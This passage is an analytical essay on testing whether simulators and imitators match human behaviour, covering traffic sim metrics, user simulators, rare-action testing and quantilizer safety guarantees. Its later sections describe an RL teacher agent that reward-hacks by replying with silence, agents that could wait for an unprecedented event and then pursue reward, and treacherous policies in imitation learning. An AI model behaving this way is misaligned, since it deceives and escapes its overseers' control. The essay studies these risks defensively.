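A copy of the recorded future can outscore a faithful simulator, even though it gives probability one to a single future when the drivers could have done other things. Suppose the car in the example stops for 4 seconds in half of its possible futures and never stops in the others. A faithful simulator has it stopped 25% of the time and scores 0.43 or 0.75, depending on which future was recorded. Its average is 0.59, while the copy's is 0.75. Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as a practical upper bound, but the gap between that and the best entry's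 0.645 doesn't show how far the entry was from the true distribution, because nobody knows what a faithful simulator would score.

The score rewards some variety. One model scored 11% better when it produced 32 different futures than when it repeated its most likely future 32 times. This is an advantage over comparing a single prediction with the recording, which penalizes a simulator for predicting a different but plausible route.

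Waymo has changed the metric since 2023. The leaderboard on its *Sim Agents* page uses the 2025 version, which adds a measure of red-light violations and changes which vehicles count towards time to collision. Waymo's *Challenges* page says there was no formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards still accept entries. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (July 2026) lists a score of 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a simulator refined with reinforcement learning. That is higher than the copy's 0.722, but the two scores come from different metrics. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SMART-R1, notes that the metric's calculations and weights change every year.

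A fairly high score doesn't require imitation. SUMO, a traffic simulator based on hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

### Does the score reward the true distribution?

Several entrants in 2023 designed their simulators to avoid collisions, for example by discarding simulated futures that contained one. Montali and colleagues observe that this can leave out the tail of the real distribution, because some drivers are distracted, and near misses and crashes happen. A self-driving car that drives badly should sometimes get hit in simulation. If the simulator removes those futures, the car looks safer than it is.

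The formula can reward this trimming. Suppose the true probability of a collision in a scene is 2%, and the simulator gives it probability q. The likelihood is q if the recording contains a collision and 1 − q if it doesn't, so the expected score is

0.02q + 0.98(1 − q) = 0.98 − 0.96q.

This score is highest at q = 0. A simulator that never produces collisions scores 0.98, while a faithful one scores 0.961. For any yes-or-no event with a true probability below one half, a simulator likewise scores highest by never producing the event. The average probability of human chess moves, used in the previous section, has the same defect.

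The challenge's stated aim is to maximize the average logarithm of the probability of the recorded future. This is a better rule than the final score because the average is highest when the simulator's distribution is correct. The final score takes logarithms only within a scene and averages the resulting likelihoods across scenes. Using logarithms throughout would cause a practical problem with only 32 simulated futures. In 32 futures, even a faithful simulator has about a 72% chance of never producing an event whose true probability is 1%. If the recording contains that event, its estimated probability is zero and the penalty is infinite.

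Some researchers report the opposite problem, that the score penalizes safe driving. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that a simulator that matched human drivers but never collided or left the road would score 0.72, compared with 0.82 for one that reproduced the recorded frequency of these events. The paper adds that many of the recorded events are probably errors in the data. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) gives an example in which noise makes the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. A policy trained to drive more safely stayed on the road more often than the original policy but scored much lower in that scene.

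The two complaints are compatible because the score depends on which scenes a simulator puts the events in. Suppose 5% of recordings contain a collision, real or apparent. A simulator without collisions averages 0.95 on this measure. One that gives every scene a 5% chance of a collision averages 0.905, although its overall frequency is right. One that produces collisions in exactly the same scenes as the recordings scores 1. Reproducing collisions raises the score only if the simulator can predict from the context where they are likely. An apparent collision might be easy to predict if the data place a car on the edge of the road when the scene starts.

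Researchers also disagree about what the double weight on these events should achieve. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) justifies it by arguing that human drivers almost never collide or leave the road, so doing either is a clear sign of unrealistic driving. This is a good reason to penalize a simulator that crashes in every tenth scene, but it doesn't help distinguish a correct event rate of 2% from an incorrect rate of zero. The distinction matters more when developers train on the score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses a reward built from it. If the wrong distribution scores higher, such training would push the simulator toward that distribution.

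### What a good driving score can miss

The Waymo score uses a separate histogram for each scene, so a simulator can't offset too much braking in one scene with too little in another, as it could if only overall frequencies were compared. The score can still hide errors in three ways.

Rare scenes hardly affect the average. With the 2023 weights, the collision measure accounts for 2/11 of the score. If a crash is imminent in 1% of scenes and a simulator gets zero on the collision measure in all of them, its score falls by about 0.002. That is less than the 0.009 by which the best 2023 entry beat a simpler version of itself.

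The histograms also discard timing and how the measures vary together. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian and then speeds up has the same speed histogram as one who speeds up and then brakes. Because each measure has its own histogram, a simulator can have the right mix of speeds and the right mix of distances while driving fast at the wrong distances. The collision measure catches these errors only when they end in a collision.

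The official score leaves out some road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that the score favors those with a long enough recorded future, so a vehicle that soon leaves the sensors' view may not count. The paper therefore adds collision and road-departure rates for all moving road users.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) shows that overall scores and behavior in dangerous situations can rank policies differently. An imitator called SMART-tiny, trained on 52 days of human driving, had the highest score, 0.755. Policies that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, with a little human data to keep them human-like, scored 0.725 but had fewer collisions and completed more of their trips. This doesn't establish which was closer to human drivers in dangerous scenes,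 because the policies with fewer collisions may have collided less often than human drivers would.

A score difference of 0.03 can accompany a large change in how closely simulated paths match the recorded ones. *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave simulators hints from the recorded future, such as a rough sketch of each car's path. The hints brought the simulated paths up to 83% closer to the recorded ones but raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.03, about the same as the difference between SMART-tiny and its rivals.

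### Real people in place of simulated customers

Simulated users have a similar role in tests of chatbots. τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. They then compared these people with 31 simulators that dealt with the same agent. Three groups of participants covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also compare people with other people.

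An index from 0 to 100 combines six scores. Four cover behavior: style, how much information the customer gives at once, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two cover the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while the human groups scored 92.7 against one another. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators were more polite, gave more details up front and expressed less frustration, which made the agent's job easier. For example, 29% of human messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

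The averages clearly differ here, so the study doesn't depend on finding a hidden error, but its index could miss one. To score reactions to errors, the researchers counted signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach across all messages, not just those that followed the agent's mistakes. A simulator that complained at random would get a perfect score if it complained as often as people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure responses to particular failures.

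The success-rate score is more specific because it compares the agent's success with people and with the simulator at each of five levels of task difficulty. GPT-5.1 came close to the human groups on reactions to errors, scoring 88.1 compared with their 93.5. But its average gap in success rates was 17 percentage points, about twice the 8 points between human groups. Matching how often people complained and pivoted was therefore not enough to make the agent succeed as often as it did with people.

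The researchers also tried to fix the simulator by adding a description of the gaps to its instructions. In a test on 50 tasks, some features moved closer to those of people, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

### Customers who did not buy

Participants in the τ-bench study had assigned goals, so they never had to decide whether they wanted a flight. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses conversations in which people made real decisions, drawn from 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of the customers were parents looking for a partner for their child, and 793 of the customers paid.

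For the main experiment, Chen took 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers, and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, the simulator received the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. This directly compares P(y|x) and Q(y|x), with one human response per context. A language model then labeled each real and simulated message as 0 (resisting), 1 (exploring), 2 (engaging), 3 (considering a purchase) or 4 (deciding to buy). The bias is the simulated label minus the real one, so a positive bias means the simulated customer is more interested than the real one.

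| Simulator | Bias, non-buyers | Bias, buyers | Average bias in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to act as the customer | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Also told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | −0.04 |

In the non-buyers' conversations, 13.5% of messages were resistant with the first simulator, compared with 25.1% in the real conversations. Customers considered a purchase in 40.1% of the simulated messages and 21.9% of the real ones. Where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. But customers decided to buy in 4.3% of messages in both sets, so a tester who checked only this figure would have found no error.

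The extra instruction nearly removed the average bias but only reduced the gap between non-buyers and buyers from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator learned to make customers lose interest but not which customers should, and that matching the average is therefore the wrong goal.

The conclusion may be true, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because a faithful imitator would usually show a gap too. Suppose two conversations are identical so far. One customer then writes "busy" and never buys (label 0), while the other considers the price and later pays (label 3). A faithful imitator has the same input in both cases, so it gives each reply a probability of one half. Its average label is therefore 1.5 for both customers, which is a bias of +1.5 for the non-buyer and −1.5 for the buyer. Comparing buyers with non-buyers repeats the mistake of choosing turns by what happened afterwards,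 which made a pooled test reject a faithful imitator.

The second simulator shows this pattern, with a positive bias for non-buyers and a negative one for buyers. The first simulator's gap also grew from 0.05 early in the conversations to 0.71 near the end. Chen attributes the growth to customers who gradually lose interest in a way the simulator can't reproduce. But it's also easier to tell from late replies whether the customer will buy, so the gap could grow even for a faithful imitator.

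The average bias is better evidence once it is corrected for the makeup of the sample. Buyers were about half of the sample but only 28% of all customers. When the groups are weighted by their true shares, the first simulator has a bias of +0.31, which means it overstated interest overall. The second was about right on average, with a bias of +0.02.

Chen also grouped the first simulator's replies by what the agent had just said. The agent's message is part of the context, so a faithful imitator should match the real customers in every row, except for differences caused by chance and the oversampling of buyers.

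| Agent's last message | Replies | Resisting: real | Resisting: simulated | Considering: real | Considering: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 85 | 10.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Sales pitch | 161 | 11.8% | 5.6% | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 169 | 18.9% | 10.7% | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Answer to an objection | 94 | 31.9% | 29.8% | 26.6% | 43.6% |
| Reassurance | 67 | 40.3% | 29.9% | 13.4% | 14.9% |

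The simulated customers showed about as much interest as real customers after neutral questions and reassurance, but far too much after a sales pitch. This is strong evidence of an error in an identifiable kind of context. An agent trained on the simulator would learn that pitches work much better than they do. Chen does not give the same breakdown for the second simulator, so its nearly correct average may hide the same error.

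### Matching a population but not its members

In Chen's experiment, the simulator continued a real conversation. In most studies, a simulator instead has a whole conversation with an agent. After the first few messages, the simulated conversation differs from the real one, so there is no human reply to compare with each simulated reply. Researchers then often compare the population of simulated conversations with the population of real ones.

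Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did this for 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Each simulator received a real user's goal and pursued it with an AI assistant. Another model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and gave feedback. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared the share of real conversations in each cluster with the share of simulated ones. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if all the shares match.

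For coding, the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246, compared with 0.028 between two groups of real users. It reproduced requests for alternatives and rejections of proposed solutions, but it missed the terse, businesslike tone of many real users and added thanks and greetings. The gaps were larger for writing. For every simulator, a simple classifier distinguished real from simulated descriptions with at least 90.9% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.82 between the two distributions. Some of this difference may come from the assistant, because the real and simulated users talked to different models.

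When the researchers clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, all the simulators looked close to people. Real and simulated users shared the same goals and used similar words, which hid the differences in behavior. So the choice of what to compare can hide errors, just as averaging can.

The cluster shares can also match when a simulator is wrong about individual users. Suppose half of the users are terse and half are chatty, and for each conversation a developer chooses at random between a simulator that is always terse and one that is always chatty. The shares match perfectly, but half of the users get the wrong personality. Mehri and colleagues found that mixing simulators at random can lower the divergence. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a divergence of 0.246 and GPT-5.4 had 0.248, while the mixture had 0.226. The mixture may also be closer to the probabilities for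 each user, if the two simulators err in opposite directions, but the clusters can't show whether it is.

*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, compared conversations one by one. A model wrote a description of each user, a simulator acted on it, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how well the result matched the real user's behavior. The average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one round of corrections and to 6.10 after ten. But the description came from the same conversation that the simulator had to reproduce, so the ratings show how well the simulator can follow a summary of a person's behavior, not how well it can predict that behavior.

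### Planting errors in simulated users

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether the scores detect planted errors. They took real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on products such as apps, games and designs, and had a simulator replay each user's part. They then planted ten kinds of error, including approving broken work, stopping early, changing the user's goal and favoring one agent. A set of scores counted as detecting an error if at least one score in the set reliably fell.

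Three existing sets of scores each detected five or six of the ten errors. A version of the behavior index from the τ-bench study detected none. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own set detected all ten, but they had chosen both the errors and the scores. Their scores for population-level fidelity compare overall patterns, such as the mix of requests and bug reports. Their scores for session-level fidelity, which they call trace-level, compare each replay with the real session it came from to check whether the simulated user kept the same goal, requirements and personality.

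Two of the planted errors show how a pooled score can hide a fault:

- **Stopping early.** The original simulator wrote more messages than real users did. Cutting its sessions short brought their length and mix of messages closer to the human average, so some population scores rose even though the simulated users had left before checking the work.
- **Approving broken work.** The researchers replaced some of the normal replays with ones that approved faulty work. When half of the replays were faulty, even the best population measure in their own set gave the normal population a higher score only 45% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. When all the replays were faulty, it did so every time.

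The second result most clearly shows an average hiding errors in identifiable contexts, because the faulty users accepted work that contained mistakes. The normal simulator may have complained more than people do, in which case a moderate number of unjustified approvals would have moved the average closer to the human average.

One of the four equally weighted parts of the population score compares how much more often real and simulated users react negatively after an agent's error than at other times. Suppose 60% of real reactions are negative after an error and 20% otherwise. A simulated user with rates of 45% and 5% has the same difference of 40 points and gets a perfect score on this part, although it complains too rarely in both situations. A simulated user that ignores errors has a difference of zero and still scores 80 out of 100, which lowers the population score by only 5 points.

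The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The first column of scores measures whether the simulated users' reactions rank nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions do.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population-level fidelity | Session-level fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| User profile with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
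| User profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

MIMESIS-9B was closer to the human population than Terra, but much worse at representing individual users. The session-level scores are useful for finding such differences on average, but they can't reliably sort individual replays. Even on the best of these scores, a normal replay scored better than a faulty one only 62% of the time.

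Session-level fidelity does not establish conditional fidelity either, because each user has only one real session. In one example, a real user wanted a YouTube channel and chose alternate history from the agent's suggestions. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries, and the judge counted this as a major change of goal. But the real user might also have chosen another topic if the agent had made different suggestions. To find out, the researchers would need people's replies to the new suggestions.

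### Ranking imitators and certifying one

One defense of pooled scores is that they are meant to identify the best of several simulators, which requires much weaker evidence than proving that any of them is faithful. As with the squared distance in the section on repetition, one human response per context can show which of two simulators is closer to people on average, but not how far the closer one still is from them. Certifying a simulator requires showing that its error is below some limit, either on average or in every context that matters.

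Inaccurate simulators can still be useful for ranking agents. In the comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, SimulatorArena ranked agents best, putting about 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order as people did (Kendall's τ = 0.67). The Sonnet 5 simulator was more faithful at both levels but got only about 26 pairs right. For a developer who only wants to know which agent people will prefer, SimulatorArena looks like the better choice, though nine agents are too few to be confident.

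Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking holds. This makes sense for choosing an agent, but it doesn't show that the simulator is valid for other uses.

A simulator with a lower average error can be a worse base for a quantilizer. Suppose imitator A is wrong by 5 percentage points in every context, while imitator B is exactly right except in 1 of every 1,000 contexts, where it is wrong by 90 points. B's average error is only 0.09 points, far below A's. But if the quantilizer's earlier choices make those contexts 100 times as common, as q = 0.01 allows, B's average error rises to 9 points while A's stays at 5, so A becomes the better base.

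Defenders can also break a pooled score down by groups of contexts, as Chen did for sales pitches. This checks calibration within each group, and it works only if the groups are defined by what happened before the response. For traffic, a tester could report separate scores for scenes in which two cars are already on a collision course during the first 1.1 seconds. Selecting the scenes that ended in a collision would make a faithful simulator look too safe, just as selecting non-buyers makes a faithful simulated customer look too interested.

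Breaking scores down by context also takes much more data. Chen had 161 replies to sales pitches, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the share of real customers who considered buying, small enough to detect a 30-point error. Splitting these replies into five equal groups by the customer's earlier tone would leave about 32 in each, with a margin of 17 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points in every group would take more than 5,000 replies to sales pitches alone.

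## Can any of these tests reach rare actions?

Chen's 161 replies to sales pitches were enough to detect an error of 30 percentage points. With a quantilizer at q = 0.01, a much smaller error can cause harm, because the quantilizer can raise an action's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

A help desk example shows how the four approaches handle an error of this size. The desk has records of 100,000 conversations, with one reply to each. The harmful class of actions is giving out a customer's address, called a leak here. In 1% of conversations, the writer claims to be the customer's relative. The worker leaks the address in 1 out of 100 of these conversations and never in the others. The imitator gives a leak a probability of 1 in 10,000 in every conversation.

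| What the tester counts | Average if the imitator is faithful | Average from the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks in all 100,000 conversations | 10 | 10 |
| Leaks in the 1,000 conversations with a supposed relative | 0.1 | 10 |
| Further leaks among the 100 nearest neighbors of each leak, if the similarity measure keeps relatives together | 0.1 | 10 |
| The same, if the measure scatters relatives among the other conversations | 0.1 | 0.1 |
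| Double leaks, with two replies to every conversation | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Leaks in 300 replies to one message from a supposed relative | 0.03 | 3 |

The overall counts agree. Every conversation has the same predicted probability, so sorting by it doesn't help, and the whole error is grouping loss. A pooled test on pairs could detect that the worker's leaks all involve relatives, but it would have to learn this from about 20 leaks among 200,000 human and imitated pairs.

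A tester who checks the right group will quickly find the error. A faithful imitator would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of producing two leaks among the supposed relatives. Even a tester who checked a million groups of this size could keep the overall false-alarm rate below 1% by setting the alarm at six leaks, which the worker would reach about 93% of the time. The obstacle is therefore getting the right group onto the list, rather than the number of groups. If no feasible check separates the relatives from the rest, the argument of Dwork and colleagues applies, and single outcomes cannot refute the uniform prediction.

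Smoothness helps here only if it holds over a wide neighborhood. If the tester compares each conversation with only its nearest neighbor, the tester can expect to find about 0.1 further leaks near the worker's ten, even with a perfect similarity measure. With 100 neighbors, the tester can expect to find about ten, but then the worker has to treat 100 conversations alike rather than two.

Pairs hardly help either. The tester would have to collect 100,000 extra replies to get a 10% chance of seeing one double leak. The pair estimate works well when the person nearly always acts the same way in the affected contexts, but here a second reply repeats a leak only 1% of the time.

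A less demanding plan is to return to the ten conversations in which the worker leaked, collect 30 new replies to each, and count only the new replies in the test. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of these 300 replies contains a leak is 95%, compared with 3% if the imitator is faithful.

### How many responses a rare action takes

If an action has probability p, the tester needs about 3/p responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and far more to estimate its probability.

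| Person's probability | Responses for a 95% chance of one occurrence | Responses to estimate it to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 960,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 96 million |

The responses can all come from one context or from many contexts in which the action has the same probability. Once the tester knows the affected group, one reply to each of 300 different messages from supposed relatives works as well as 300 replies to one message, and covers more cases. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons, labeling new items can be better than relabeling old ones when the budget is large.

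Errors in the records also matter when leaks are this rare. If the software that labels replies mistakes 1 harmless reply in 10,000 for a leak, it adds ten false leaks to the ten real ones. A person would have to read every reply the software flags.

### When the imitator gives too much probability

The worker never leaks in the 99,000 ordinary conversations, but the imitator gives leaks a small probability there. If the value estimate favors leaks, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could produce 990 leaks in these conversations.

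An error of this kind is easy to find if it is concentrated in one group of conversations. Suppose the imitator gives leaks a probability of 1% in 1,000 conversations and almost none elsewhere, and the worker never leaks in those 1,000. The tester can find this group without any human data by sorting all the conversations by the imitator's probability of a leak. If the imitator were faithful, the expected number of leaks in the group would be ten, and the probability of seeing none would be less than 0.00005.

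More generally, the tester can add up Q(A|x), the imitator's probability of the harmful class A, over any group of conversations. If the sum is S and the imitator is faithful, the probability of seeing no occurrences is about e⁻ˢ. S has to reach about 3 before a count of zero is significant at the 5% level.

If an imitator gives leaks the same low probability in every context, sorting contexts by that probability can't distinguish between them. In the original example, the worker's ten leaks to supposed relatives make up for the missing leaks elsewhere, so the total matches the imitator's prediction. Even if the worker never leaks, an imitator that gives leaks a probability just below 3/n in every context will pass a test on n responses. A quantilizer can raise this probability to 3/(nq), which for q = 0.01 means up to 300 leaks in its next n decisions. A larger dataset lowers the leak probability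 that can go undetected, but an agent that makes more decisions has more chances to leak.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the difference in scale between tests and use by measuring how likely a model is to show a behavior in response to each test query, then extrapolating to a large deployment. A developer could use this to predict how high Q(A|x) will get among millions of future conversations, but not whether the person would do the same in them. The paper also warns that searching for rare behaviors can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice. Their rarity is less reassuring for a quantilizer, because its selection can make rare cases common.

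### Why selection leads to untested contexts

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses from responses that make up 1% of the imitator's probability, so about 99% of the human replies provide no evidence about the actions it will take. Its replies can also lead to conversations that people rarely have, as with the arguments about compensation. After three filtered turns, even a one-in-a-million course of events can become the usual one. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that stronger selection makes the model more likely to stop imitating a person, for example by playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be one.

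In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why imitators are unreliable in new situations. They study agents that maximize a reward but have to stay close to an imitator. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the imitator's, averaged over the agent's own actions. For a quantilizer, this divergence is at most log(1/q) per decision, or 4.6 for q = 0.01.

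For every model of the human that fits the records, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-seeking actions. Both fit the records equally well, so a careful Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to the switch. An agent can wait for such an event and then seek reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound on this divergence that depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe, but not on the amount of training data. This is the hidden-rule problem in contexts that nobody has observed. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis, which no real system can do.

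Their experiment used Mixtral, a language model, as the imitator. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. With a budget of 10, the teacher moved partway towards the same strategy. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the budget-20 teacher in 88.7% of comparisons.

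A budget of 10 lets the agent commit to a course of action that the imitator would follow in about 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering with silence. They are probably right, but they had no human replies to these conversations, so they could only guess how much the imitator differs from people.

### Choosing where to ask people again

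A tester who can collect 1,000 new replies could choose the contexts where the imitator's probability of a leak, Q(A|x), is highest. If that probability is 1% in those contexts and averages 1 in 10,000 overall, the expected number of leaks under Q is ten, compared with 0.1 in a random sample. If Q(A|x) is the same in every context, choosing contexts this way doesn't help.

A second model can help choose which inputs to test. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) picks inputs on which this second model, called the surrogate, disagrees most with the model under test, then reweights the results to keep the estimated average error unbiased. On text-classification tasks, the estimates were typically 25% to 50% more accurate than those from random sampling.

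At the help desk, a surrogate that had learned the pattern would give a leak a 1% probability when a supposed relative writes, and the disagreement would direct the tester to those cases. But it would have only about ten leaks to learn from. Two models can also be wrong on the same inputs, like the eight networks that Johnson and colleagues tested on photographs. In one case, active testing did poorly because the dataset contained many wrong labels. This is a concern for rare actions because a wrong label can look just like a rare action.

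Reweighting can also fail. If the surrogate makes an important input 100 times less likely to enter the sample, that input gets 100 times the weight when it does appear and can dominate the estimate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that reweighted methods did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks of generated answers. They instead sorted the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers varied in meaning, and sampled from every group. This saved 22.9% of the labels on average. For an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same saving would reduce 30,000 responses to about 23,000. Both papers also estimate an average error, which can hide the contexts that matter.

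Predicting where people will disagree has a similar limit. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) finds that an item's text predicts human disagreement moderately well, and suggests assigning more raters to divisive items. But models often underestimate disagreement on the items where people disagree most.

No choice of contexts solves the problem of low probabilities. Suppose the tester finds a conversation in which the quantilizer is about to leak an address, and asks 300 workers what they would do. If none of them would leak it, this is hardly evidence against an imitator that gave leaks a probability of 1 in 10,000, since even if workers did leak at that rate, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no leaks among 300. The developer could instead block every class of actions that is too improbable to test. This would protect customers but also remove rare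 replies that are unusually good, which are the reason for using a quantilizer.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda take a different approach in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They design the imitator to underestimate probabilities, so that nobody has to detect an overestimate afterwards. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It ranks the candidate policies by posterior weight, which combines a prior weight with how well each policy predicted the human's past actions.
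2. It keeps every policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more policies.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it.
4. If the policies disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to choose.

Suppose two policies remain possible for the help-desk worker. One gives leaks a probability of 1 in 10,000 everywhere, and the other gives them 1 in 100 for supposed relatives and zero otherwise. The imitator uses the lower probability in each case, which is 1 in 10,000 for supposed relatives and zero for everyone else. It therefore avoids the harmful error of leaking more often than the worker would, whichever policy is right. Over 100,000 conversations, it consults the worker roughly 20 times.

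The imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, as long as the true policy is among those it keeps. A quantilizer that uses only these probabilities therefore keeps its cost bound relative to the person. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for limits on KL divergence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same idea directly to harm, using the plausible theories to put an upper bound on the probability of harm.

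Let w be the prior weight of the true policy, |A| the number of possible actions and θₜ the probability of asking at step t. The main guarantees are:

- The imitator keeps the true policy at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking has to fall towards zero, but the limit on the sum can be enormous. In a toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients, and the imitator starts with about half a million candidate policies. With equal prior weights and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait without exceeding it. In 20 simulations, though, the imitator asked only about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

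The guarantee is much stronger for actions the person never takes than for rare ones. An action with zero probability under the true policy keeps zero probability, but a rare action can become more common because the imitator may take it and the human may choose it when asked. Its probability in one step can grow by a factor of up to 1 + θₜ. If the imitator asks 10% of the time for 100 steps, the probability of a whole sequence can grow by a factor of nearly 14,000. Another theorem limits the probability of any bad event, but with constants as large as those in the toy example, the limit is uninformative for an event that the human would cause one time in a million.

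### What the guarantee assumes

In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post in which Cohen announced the result, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the number of queries. Suppose there are N candidate policies and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, all the wrong policies recommend the same catastrophe, and on each of the others, a single wrong policy disagrees with the human. Nobody knows in advance which decision is which, so the imitator has to ask about all N. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w might be smaller than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

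Cohen agreed about the worst case and said the proven bound is even worse. But he thought the example was unrealistic because he expected most wrong policies to fail early. If each observation eliminates half of them, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a method for people who always answer a given question the same way. If treacherous policies have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true policy has at least δ, the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano accepted this for the simplified case, but thought ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

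In the help-desk example, "leaks only to supposed relatives" is a short rule, so the prior could give it a reasonable weight. If the 1,000 affected conversations had nothing in common, a description of the true policy would have to include a list of them, which takes about 8,000 binary digits. With a prior that halves the weight for every extra digit, its weight w would be about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and α would have to be smaller still.

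The true policy also has to be on the list, an assumption called realizability. If each candidate's probability of a leak is the same in every conversation, the candidates can all put it at 1 in 10,000, and the imitator makes the original error without asking anyone. The 2021 paper acknowledges that realizability is often infeasible. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that it often fails in practice, for example because a robot and a person have different senses and bodies.

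*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can matter in language models. Training on the expert's answers was enough for the student to match its accuracy when the expert was a further-trained version of the student's own base model. But the student fell well short on a set of school mathematics problems when the expert was a much stronger model. A person is probably more like the second expert, although the study measured correct answers, not how closely the student's probabilities matched the expert's.

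There is also no practical version of this imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible policies, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss important possibilities.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a later guarantee for situations that never repeat. Its agent asks a human mentor for help whenever the current situation is too far from any relevant situation it has already asked about. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total excess risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's falls to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The proof assumes that the mentor always acts the same way in the same situation, so it does not cover a worker who leaks 1%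 of the time. It also assumes that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is about as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one.

The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the agent would ask about 100,000 questions in a million steps with two features, and about 530,000 with ten. With 300 features, as in a typical list of numbers representing a piece of text, it would ask a question at about 98% of steps.
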